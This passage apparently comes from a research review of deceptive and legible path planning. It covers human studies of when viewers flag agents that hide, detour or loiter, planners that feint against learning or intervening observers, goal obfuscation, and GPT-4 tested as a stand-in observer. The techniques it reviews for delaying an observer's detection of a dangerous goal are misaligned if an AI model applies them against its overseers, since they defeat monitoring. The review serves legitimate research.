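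Viewers could press "Suspicious" at any moment, and after that "Stop", or they could press "Safe". Each saw five kinds of behaviour in every setting. Two were efficient plans, one for a safe goal and one for a dangerous goal. The other three also aimed at dangerous goals:

- A hiding plan kept a safe goal about as likely as the dangerous one.
- A loitering agent went efficiently to the edge of the region where its goal would become obvious, then moved at random before finishing.
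- A detouring agent went halfway to its goal, set off purposefully for a random place, and repeated this until it was close. Masters and colleagues call this shoe-tying, after the film detective who stops to tie a lace while following a suspect.

| Behaviour | Videos in which viewers pressed "Suspicious" | Distance from the nearest dangerous goal at that point | Actions from "Suspicious" to "Stop" |
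|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, safe goal | 23% | 13.8 steps | 0.7 |
| Efficient, dangerous goal | 92% | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Hiding | 85% | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Detouring | 88% | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Loitering | 87% | 14.6 | 8.2 |

People raised the alarm most often about the agent that went straight to the dangerous goal. They found the three odd behaviours more suspicious than the efficient plan for a safe goal, but not more suspicious than the efficient plan for a dangerous one. Hiding and detouring let the agent get closer to its goal before anyone objected (p < 0.001 for the two together), although distances varied widely between viewings.

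This fits poorly with the idea that inefficiency itself makes people suspicious. Every detour is inefficient for all the known goals, so Masters and Sardina's measure would fall steadily, yet viewers let the detouring agent come about three steps nearer than the efficient one. Viewers seem to have reacted mainly to the agent appearing to approach something dangerous.

Masters and colleagues regard loitering as the most suspicious behaviour because people waited longest between flagging it and stopping it. A simpler explanation may be that a loitering agent makes many moves without getting nearer to its goal, so viewers can watch for longer before they have to act.

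A legible robot that exaggerates behaves oddly on the way to a safe goal. None of the videos included this combination, so the study does not show whether exaggeration alarms people.

### Recognising people who deceive

An observer can reasonably lose confidence when facing a deceiver, but this does not reveal the true goal. In *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, Le, Singh and Miller (2021) compared several recognisers on people who were trying to mislead, and added their gaze as a second source of evidence.

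In the first study, 30 people moved a vehicle across grid maps with three to six possible destinations while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They played ten maps normally, ten while disguising their route, and ten while disguising both their route and gaze. The second study used recordings of 40 people playing Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players claim railway routes and can block each other. Half of the players knew their opponent could see where they were looking, and tried to mislead with their eyes.

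The new recogniser makes two allowances for deceptive gaze. It gives some credit to goals away from the point of focus, since a deceiver may watch her real goal out of the corner of her eye. It also distrusts goals that she stares at. Each goal gets an honesty score of

1 / (1 + exp(0.05 × (viewing time in milliseconds − 350)))

The table gives the average probability that each recogniser assigned to the true goal.

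| Evidence | Map game: normal | Map game: disguised route | Map game: disguised route and gaze | Board game: natural gaze | Board game: deceptive gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Moves, with less confidence after waste | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Moves and gaze at face value | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Moves and gaze, allowing for deception | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

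Masters and Sardina's adjustment, in the second row, never helped, even when the observer was right to doubt what it saw. Le and colleagues explain that it can flatten the probabilities but cannot raise that of the real goal. Strictly, flattening does raise the real goal's probability when it is below an even share, but on these maps it was above that share often enough for the average to fall.

Gaze made little difference to accuracy in the map game, where players could remember one red square without looking at it. It made a large difference in the board game, because players had to keep finding their routes on a crowded map. A deceptive planner that models only what its path reveals could therefore fail if the observer is watching something else that the planner doesn't control.

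The honesty score is hard to interpret. Its threshold of 350 milliseconds comes from the length of a single ordinary look, but the formula as printed applies it to the total time spent looking at a goal. Two 300-millisecond looks at the same goal would bring the score almost to zero. The recogniser may therefore do well against deceptive gaze partly because it discounts any goal people look at repeatedly.

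### Observers who learn

Suppose an observer expects whichever has been more common in past encounters, an honest approach or a feint, and starts as if she had seen nine honest approaches and one feint. A planner that always feints fools her in the first eight encounters, has an even chance in the ninth, and never fools her again. If each feint carries a path penalty of 0.2, its total score over 400 encounters is about −72. A planner that feints at random half the time would have an expected total of 160.

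*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* reports a more realistic version of this contest. The observer is a neural network pretrained on honest paths across the same grid maps, which have five possible goals. In each of 400 episodes, it receives roughly the first half of a path and estimates the goal. It then receives the complete path and the true goal, and retrains.

The planners built for a fixed observer, including Liu and colleagues' ambiguity planner, steadily became less effective. The ambiguity planner did quite well at first, partly because the network had no experience of deceptive paths. But it kept using much the same route, and by the last episode the network identified the true goal early in the journey. In another test, a simulated pirate chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the network rated most likely. The pirate caught every kind of agent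 more often as the network gained experience.

Adapting after each episode slowed the decline but did not stop it, because the planner was always correcting for the observer it had just met, which had since retrained. The proposed remedy is for the planner to adjust its behaviour after every episode and, every second episode, to also adjust the starting point for these adjustments. It chooses the starting point by calculating how well it would be doing after the next few rounds of mutual adjustment, so it partly accounts for how the observer will change. This planner kept the network's probability for the true goal lower than any of the others did throughout the 400 episodes, though its paths were slightly longer. The pirate's success against it also rose, but more slowly.

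After each episode, the planner received the probability that the observer had assigned to each goal. A real adversary would rarely reveal this, and a planner that had to infer it from the observer's actions would probably adapt more slowly.

The formal definition uses a single true goal for the whole sequence of episodes. If the experiments did the same, an observer could name the goal she saw last time, whatever path the planner chose. To hide from a learner indefinitely, a planner must have a goal that varies in a way she can't predict, and its early movements must not depend on which goal it has.

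### Observers who can intervene

So far the observer has only formed beliefs. If she can also act on them, a planner needs to know what she will do, and two observers with the same belief may do different things. Suppose she can block one of two corridors. Blocking the right-hand corridor costs the agent 10 extra units if its goal is on the right and nothing if it is on the left. Blocking the left-hand one costs 6 if the goal is on the left and nothing otherwise. If b is her probability for the right-hand goal, she blocks the right-hand corridor when

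10 × b > 6 × (1 − b), or b > 0.375

An agent heading right has to bring her belief below 0.375. Keeping her perfectly undecided, at 0.5, gains it nothing because she still blocks its corridor. Lowering her belief further, to 0.05 for example, would lengthen its path for no benefit. If she could not block either corridor, any detour to influence her beliefs would be wasted.

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* builds such choices into the planner's objective. The observer can place one obstacle at one of several points, and she picks the one that most increases the agent's expected travel cost given her beliefs. The planner can minimise the cost of the obstacle she would actually choose, which leads to feints. Alternatively, it can minimise the largest expected cost she thinks she could impose, which in the corridor example is lowest at b =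 0.375. Both approaches use Savas and colleagues' observer model and need only slightly more computation than their planner.

Savas and colleagues' planner assumes a passive observer, and in simulations on two grid maps it often chose unsuitable paths. On one map it mostly took the shortest route, although a feint would have drawn the obstacle away. On the other, it detoured past goals whose routes the observer couldn't affect.

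How much this mattered depended on when the observer intervened. Each map had a period when both her beliefs and the agent's costs were sensitive to the agent's position, from steps 1 to 5 on the first map and steps 19 to 30 on the second. If she intervened during that period on the first map, the new planner's total paths were shorter than the passive-observer planner's. On the second map, the new planner beat the passive-observer planner's feints throughout the period, but beat its ambiguous paths only until step 26. Outside these periods, the passive-observer planner did better on the first map and results were mixed on the second.

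The simulated observer also formed her beliefs exactly as the planner assumed, so these comparisons measure only the loss from ignoring what she can do, not the loss from misjudging how she thinks. With a threshold like the one in the corridor example, a small error about how she thinks could cause a large loss. A planner that expects to leave her belief at 0.36 but actually leaves it at 0.39 takes the detour and still meets the obstacle.

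## Ways to plan when the observer is uncertain

A planner that does not know how its observer reasons may still be able to list the possibilities. If it also knows roughly how likely each one is, it can choose the plan that does best on average.

### Averaging over observer models

The planner gives each observer model a weight, the probability that this model is the right one, and picks the plan with the highest

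average value = sum over models of [weight × V(plan, model)]

It has to evaluate every candidate plan once for each model, so the work grows in step with the length of the list.

Planning for an observer with the average β can favor a different plan than averaging over the possible observers. In the earlier example with three goals, plan A separates the true goal widely from one decoy and slightly from the other, while plan B separates it moderately from both. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the observer's β is 0.2 and a 20% chance that it is 3. Plan A is slightly better for an observer with the average β, 0.76. But averaged over the two possible observers, the probability of the true goal is 0.49 under A and 0.50 under B, because switching from A to B lowers it by 0.02 for the first observer and raises it by 0.13 for the second.

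Worst-case planning does not use the weights and chooses the plan whose lowest value across the models is highest. It can choose a different plan from averaging in the previous section's bottle game, even with the same scoring. Suppose the arm can either feint towards the decoy or move up the middle, and the observer either believes what the motion suggests or infers the opposite.

| Plan | Observer who believes | Observer who inverts | Average if 20% invert | Average if 50% invert | Worst case |
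|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feint | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Up the middle | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A planner that averages over observers feints as long as fewer than 36% of them invert. A worst-case planner always chooses the middle path, which scores 0.16 less per encounter than feinting if 20% of observers invert. But averaging needs the right weights. A planner that assumes 20% when the real figure is 50% still feints, and scores 0.14 less per encounter than it would on the middle path.

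Worst-case planning depends instead on having the right list of models. Suppose the list also includes an observer who already knows the goal, perhaps because she overheard an instruction. Against her, the feint scores −0.20, the middle path −0.06 and a direct reach 0. A direct reach never scores below 0 against the other two observers either, so it has the best worst-case score. The planner therefore chooses it and gives up on deception, however unlikely the new observer is.

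If the planner meets the same person repeatedly, it can revise the weights after each encounter with Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of her reaction under that model

An observer's reaction helps the planner identify the right observer model only if the models predict different reactions. After a feint, a believer goes for the decoy and an inverter goes for the true goal, so one encounter is enough to tell them apart. After the middle path, both guess, so the planner learns nothing.

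Suppose each model starts with a weight of 50%. For a single encounter, the middle path has the higher average score, at 0.44 versus 0.30 for the feint. A planner that considers only the current encounter will choose the middle path every time and never learn which observer it is facing. Over two encounters, feinting first is better, with an average total of 0.92 compared with 0.88 for taking the middle path twice. The first feint averages 0.30 and reveals the observer's type. The planner can then feint again against a believer or take the middle path against an inverter, which averages 0.62.

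This calculation assumes that the observer reasons the same way both times. In Dragan and colleagues' repeated game, some people stopped believing the dot after seeing it feint, so a test that identifies a believer may also turn her into an inverter.

The experiments described so far do not show whether averaging helps with real people, because each planner used one observer model at a time. MacNally and colleagues came closest by testing a planner on two simulated observers it had not planned for. Averaging over all three observers would have penalised the looping that delayed the landmark observer.

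### Hiding a goal from any observer

Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, plan for the worst case without listing any observer models. Their agent travels across a map of junctions. The observer knows the map, the starting point and the possible destinations, and sees the agent at some or all of the junctions.

The planner works out a set of paths that includes at least one to every destination, not only to the true one. A path discloses its destination at the first junction where every path in the set that has looked the same so far leads to the same place. The distance still to go from there is the path's disclosing distance. The planner judges a set by its largest disclosing distance and by its most expensive path, with cost measured as a multiple of the shortest route. It can then solve either of two problems:

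- Find the cheapest set whose disclosing distance is at most λ.
- Find the set with the smallest disclosing distance whose cost is at most C.

Whenever the agent travels, it picks at random among the paths in the set that lead to its destination.

For the two bottles, a set could contain one path to each, with both paths going up the middle before they split.

| Where the two paths split | Cost, as a multiple of the direct reach | Distance left when the goal becomes clear |
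|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 10 |
| After four units | 1.06 | 6.6 |
| After seven units | 1.17 | 4.7 |
| Midway between the bottles | 1.33 | 4.2 |

The distance cannot fall below 4.2, because no point is closer than that to both bottles. Bernardini and colleagues prove that every map has such a limit, however large the budget. It depends on how close the agent can get to two destinations at once, and it is zero if a single junction leads straight to both. Reaching the limit can add a lot to the plan's cost. With the bottles, splitting half a unit further away saves nearly half the extra cost. In tests on grids and city maps, the cost also dropped sharply once the permitted distance was large enough for the paths to split at a lower-cost junction.

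Bernardini and colleagues also prove that two patterns are enough to build an optimal set. In the first, paths to neighbouring destinations share a route and split late, as with the bottles. The second is for an isolated destination, which has no neighbour to share the last stretch with, so the agent first goes close to it. From there, one path finishes the trip, and two others continue together towards a pair of neighbouring destinations before splitting. The algorithm uses ordinary shortest-path searches to find the optimal pattern for each destination. On grids with 40,000 junctions and 12 destinations, it took less than four minutes on average.

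Bernardini and colleagues promise protection "regardless of the observer's behavior", meaning that until the agent is within the disclosing distance, the observer cannot rule out every other destination, even if she knows the whole set of paths and has watched many trips. The proof makes no assumption about her β, her prior or how suspicious she is. In an example with four destinations on a 10-by-10 grid, they compare their robust set of paths with one that makes each path as ambiguous as possible on its own. If the observer learns the second set, one destination becomes obvious from the start. The robust set keeps that destination ambiguous for four steps at the same path cost.

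However, the guarantee covers only which destinations are possible, not how likely each one is. Suppose A and B are neighbours and C is isolated. The set then has one path to C and two each to A and B, with one path in each pair passing close to C first. An agent heading for C always takes the route towards C, while an agent heading for A or B does so half the time. With equal priors, an observer who knows this and sees the agent approaching C gives C a probability of 0.50, and A and B 0.25 each. A literal observer, who expects efficient behaviour, would be much more confident of C. When the agent is heading for C, the method can therefore keep the informed observer uncertain while the literal observer guesses correctly.

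This approach also gives up what a feint could gain against observers who would believe it, and it makes some other trips longer. Trips to C stay ambiguous only because some trips to A and B take a longer route. Bernardini and colleagues add that their definition counts a destination as hidden if at least one other remains possible, and that some applications may need a stricter definition.

The tests measured only computing time and path cost, and used neither a goal recogniser nor human observers. The proof applies even to observers the planner never modelled, but it can't be used to predict how often a person would guess the destination.

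### Several known observers at once

Sometimes the planner knows its observers well but needs to treat them differently. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, plan for a friend and an enemy who watch the same agent through different sensors. As in their earlier planner, success depends on how many goals remain possible for each observer at the end.

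In their example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. The friend can use a barcode database to look up which factory a package came from, while the enemy can't tell any of the packages apart. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend still has four pairs to consider. If it loads both from factory A, she knows exactly which pair it has, and the enemy still has all six to consider.

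The planner tries to maximise the goal difference, which for n candidate goals is

(goals still possible for the enemy − goals still possible for the friend) / (n − 1)

This measure is 1 when the truck loads both packages from A, and 0.4 when it takes one from each factory. It can give the same score to plans with very different results. With five candidate goals, a plan that leaves five possible for the enemy and four for the friend scores 0.25, as does a plan that leaves two for the enemy and one for the friend. Only the second plan lets the friend identify the goal. The planner can rule out the first by requiring that at least k goals remain possible for the enemy and at most j for the friend. If all the goals are equally likely beforehand, the enemy's chance of identifying the true one is then at most 1/k, and the friend's is at least 1/j.

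Kulkarni and colleagues offer two algorithms. One writes the task as an integer program, an optimisation problem over yes-or-no variables, and finds the plan with the highest goal difference for a given number of steps. The other searches for any plan that meets the requirements for k and j. They tested the algorithms on 30 problems in each of six domains. The integer program achieved a higher goal difference than the search in the three simpler domains but could not run on the three harder ones. The search solved all but 7 of the 90 problems in the harder domains within a twenty-minute limit. They also tried planners built only for friends or only for enemies, and some of their plans left the enemy with fewer possible goals than the friend.

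The approach needs accurate knowledge of the two observers' sensors and of what they already know. The tests used only simulated observers, which had exactly the sensors the planner assumed. The search doesn't pick its decoy goals at random, so an enemy who can rerun it might guess the true goal with a probability above 1/k.

The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* can handle more than two observers. Each has her own field of view and a motive between −1, for a determined enemy, and 1, for a close friend. The stated objective uses Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score, calculated on the part of the path that each observer can see:

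sum over friends of [motive × legibility] + sum over enemies of [size of motive × (1 − legibility)]

The planner makes random changes to a path and shifts it towards the better versions. If the observer is an enemy, the planner either sends the agent towards a decoy while she can see the agent or keeps the agent out of her sight.

In one test, a single friend could see only part of the map. The path that was most legible to an observer who could see the whole map left her view, so its legibility for her was only 0.333, compared with 0.440 for a straight line. Planning for the wrong field of view was therefore worse than ignoring her. The planner that was given her actual field of view reached 0.452, only slightly better than the straight line. It did much better with a friend and an enemy whose views partly overlapped, finding a path that had a legibility of 0.540 for the friend and stayed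 entirely out of the enemy's view.

The planner had fewer options when one observer's field of view lay entirely inside the other's. In a test with a friend of motive 1 and an enemy of motive −0.25, the planned path was less legible than the straight line to both observers, with legibility falling from 0.431 to 0.390 for the friend and from 0.442 to 0.400 for the enemy. The planned path also did worse on the stated objective, scoring 0.54 against 0.57 for the straight line. This is probably because the planner optimises a different formula, which rewards the enemy's belief in one particular decoy.

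A planner that is unsure which of several observers is watching could use the same kind of sum, with the probability of each observer in place of the size of each motive. But these tests don't show how well that would work with an unfamiliar observer, because they were simulations in which every observer had the field of view and way of reasoning that the planner assumed.

### Learning the observer from people's responses

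A planner that cannot list plausible observer models may be able to learn one. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) point out in *SLOT-V* that researchers already collect suitable data when they test legible motion by showing people a path and asking them to guess the goal. Researchers can train a neural network to predict the share of people who choose each goal.

The network, V, looks at one point on the path and one goal at a time, and rates how strongly being at that point suggests that goal. The model adds up these ratings and converts the totals into probabilities:

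score(G) = sum of V(point, relative to G) over all points on the path

P(G | path) = exp(score(G)) / sum of exp(score) over all goals

The network uses only a point's position relative to a single goal, so the model also works on tables where the number or arrangement of objects is new. A planner can use the model in place of a hand-written formula.

Wallkötter and colleagues generated 100,000 random paths for a simulated robot arm and labelled them with four existing formulas, including those of Dragan and Srinivasa and of Nikolaidis and colleagues. They trained a separate version of their model on each formula's labels, but have not yet trained it on data from people. The version trained on Dragan and Srinivasa's formula was 94% accurate on new paths, 90% on new arrangements of objects and 92% on tables with four or eight objects, numbers that were not in its training data. Accuracy was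 slightly lower for Nikolaidis and colleagues' formula.

These tests show that one kind of network can imitate several observer models, but not which model, if any, fits people. Each version was also tested only on the observer it had learned from. The random paths are an advantage because they include odd routes like those that belief-targeting planners look for.

The model needed about 10,000 paths to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label. If each path needed guesses from 20 people, about as many as Dragan and colleagues collected for each path and stopping point, people would have to make 200,000 guesses. Another method, which learned from ranked pairs of paths, needed about ten times as much data.

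Even with enough data, the model could not learn whether people give more weight to first impressions or to recent moves, because its score adds up the agent's positions regardless of their order. It also cannot represent the direction of movement, which was the cue that participants in Taylor and colleagues' restaurant study mentioned most often.

A robot can also learn to be legible without an explicit model of the observer. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017) had a humanoid robot reach for one of several coloured buttons. A person had to press a button of the same colour as soon as she was confident which one the robot would press. The robot earned a reward when the pair finished quickly and without mistakes, so it tried variations of its movement and kept those that earned more. Its movement became more legible because the person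 could act sooner when she recognised the goal sooner, although the reward did not measure legibility directly. Stulp, Grizou and colleagues (2015) had already taken this approach in two experiments with people in *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions*.

With this method, a person may get faster only because she learns the robot's habits, even if a stranger would find the movement no clearer. To check for this, Busch and colleagues tested movements on people the robot had not practised with, a test the other methods here lack. In experiments with 30 participants, movements tuned to one person were also more legible to others. How far the improvement carried over depended on how the robot's software represented its movements.

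A robot that learns this way has to practise with people, and it learns how to move in only one task. Wallkötter and colleagues note that such methods usually need retraining, and often new data, when the surroundings change. Deception poses a further problem, because an opponent has no reason to reveal what she believes, whereas a partner's speed is a convenient measure of how well she understood.

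*An Actor-Critic Approach for Legible Robot Motion Planner* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches. One neural network chooses the robot's movements, and a second stands in for the observer by predicting how a movement will continue. The robot's reward depends on how legible its movement is according to this prediction. Practising with a network is much easier than practising with people, but the robot may learn movements that are legible only to the network. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with people.

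### A language model as the observer

A language model might serve as an observer model without any new data, because it has learned from a great deal of writing about how people interpret behaviour. A robot could describe a plan in words, ask the model what an observer would think of it, and discard the plan if the answer was unfavourable. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, could fill this role.

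One study used 20 situations, four in each of five settings. In one, a robot has to take a block to a location on its left or one on its right. It picks up the block and takes a step to the left, and the question is whether an observer would find this legible. In the other situations, the question is whether a plan is predictable, matches what the observer expected or hides the goal. One hundred people answered the same written questions, with 20 people for each setting.

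GPT-4 did well on these plain descriptions, and by the researchers' statistical test its answers were closer to people's answers than to the correct ones. An observer model should do this, since a planner needs to know what people will think, even when they are wrong. But the test compares only the overall distribution of answers, so two groups that each answered yes half the time would pass it even if they disagreed about every situation.

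Verma and colleagues then made changes that should have been easy to handle:

- They added irrelevant information, such as a label on the robot that the observer could not make use of. GPT-4's accuracy dropped for all four kinds of question.
- They added a sentence explaining that the observer could not see the robot, and allowed "can't say" as an answer. GPT-4 got 1 of the 20 situations right.
- They asked each question ten times. GPT-4 switched between yes and no.

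The last result is weak evidence because the switching occurred at the highest randomness setting, where answers vary by design. The result for the unseen robot is more serious for a planner. Nikolaidis and colleagues' planner and the one in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* depend on information about what each observer can see, and a stand-in that ignores this would approve signals that nobody sees.

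To check that people could cope with the same changes, Verma and colleagues showed 20 others a video of a real robot picking up the block and stepping left. Ninety per cent correctly judged the movement legible, and 85% still did when the robot wore a label too small to read. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% chose "can't say" and the rest chose "no". The scoring treats "no" as a mistake, although a viewer could reasonably consider a movement she can't see not legible to her. A version of GPT-4 that could process images answered that it could not see the blurred robot, but still got the legibility question wrong. The study tested people on these changes in only one situation, so it doesn't show how they would have done on the other 19.

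The tests used GPT-4 as it was in September 2023. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones may not make the same mistakes as often. The tests are still useful because they distinguish a model that tracks what the observer knows from one that responds to familiar wording.

Verma and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's, but they did not have a robot use GPT-4 to choose plans and then show those plans to people. That would be a harder test, because a planner that searches for the highest rating is likely to find plans that GPT-4 overrates.
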